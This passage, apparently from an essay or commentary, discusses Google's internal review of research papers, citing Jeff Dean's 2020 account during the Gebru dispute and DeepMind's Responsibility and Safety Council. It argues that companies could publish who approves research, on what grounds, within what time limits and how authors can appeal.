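During the Gebru dispute in 2020, Dean wrote that Google's internal review involved a wide range of researchers, ethicists, and policy and privacy advisers, and was meant to be as rigorous as journal review. Google DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council that checks research and other projects against the company's AI principles. Neither description specifies who makes the final decision or how an author can appeal it, and Dean's predates both research agents and the restrictions the Financial Times reported.

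The companies may well have detailed internal rules. They could publish them without revealing trade secrets, since a single page could list the approvers by job title, the permitted grounds for refusal, the time limits and how to appeal.
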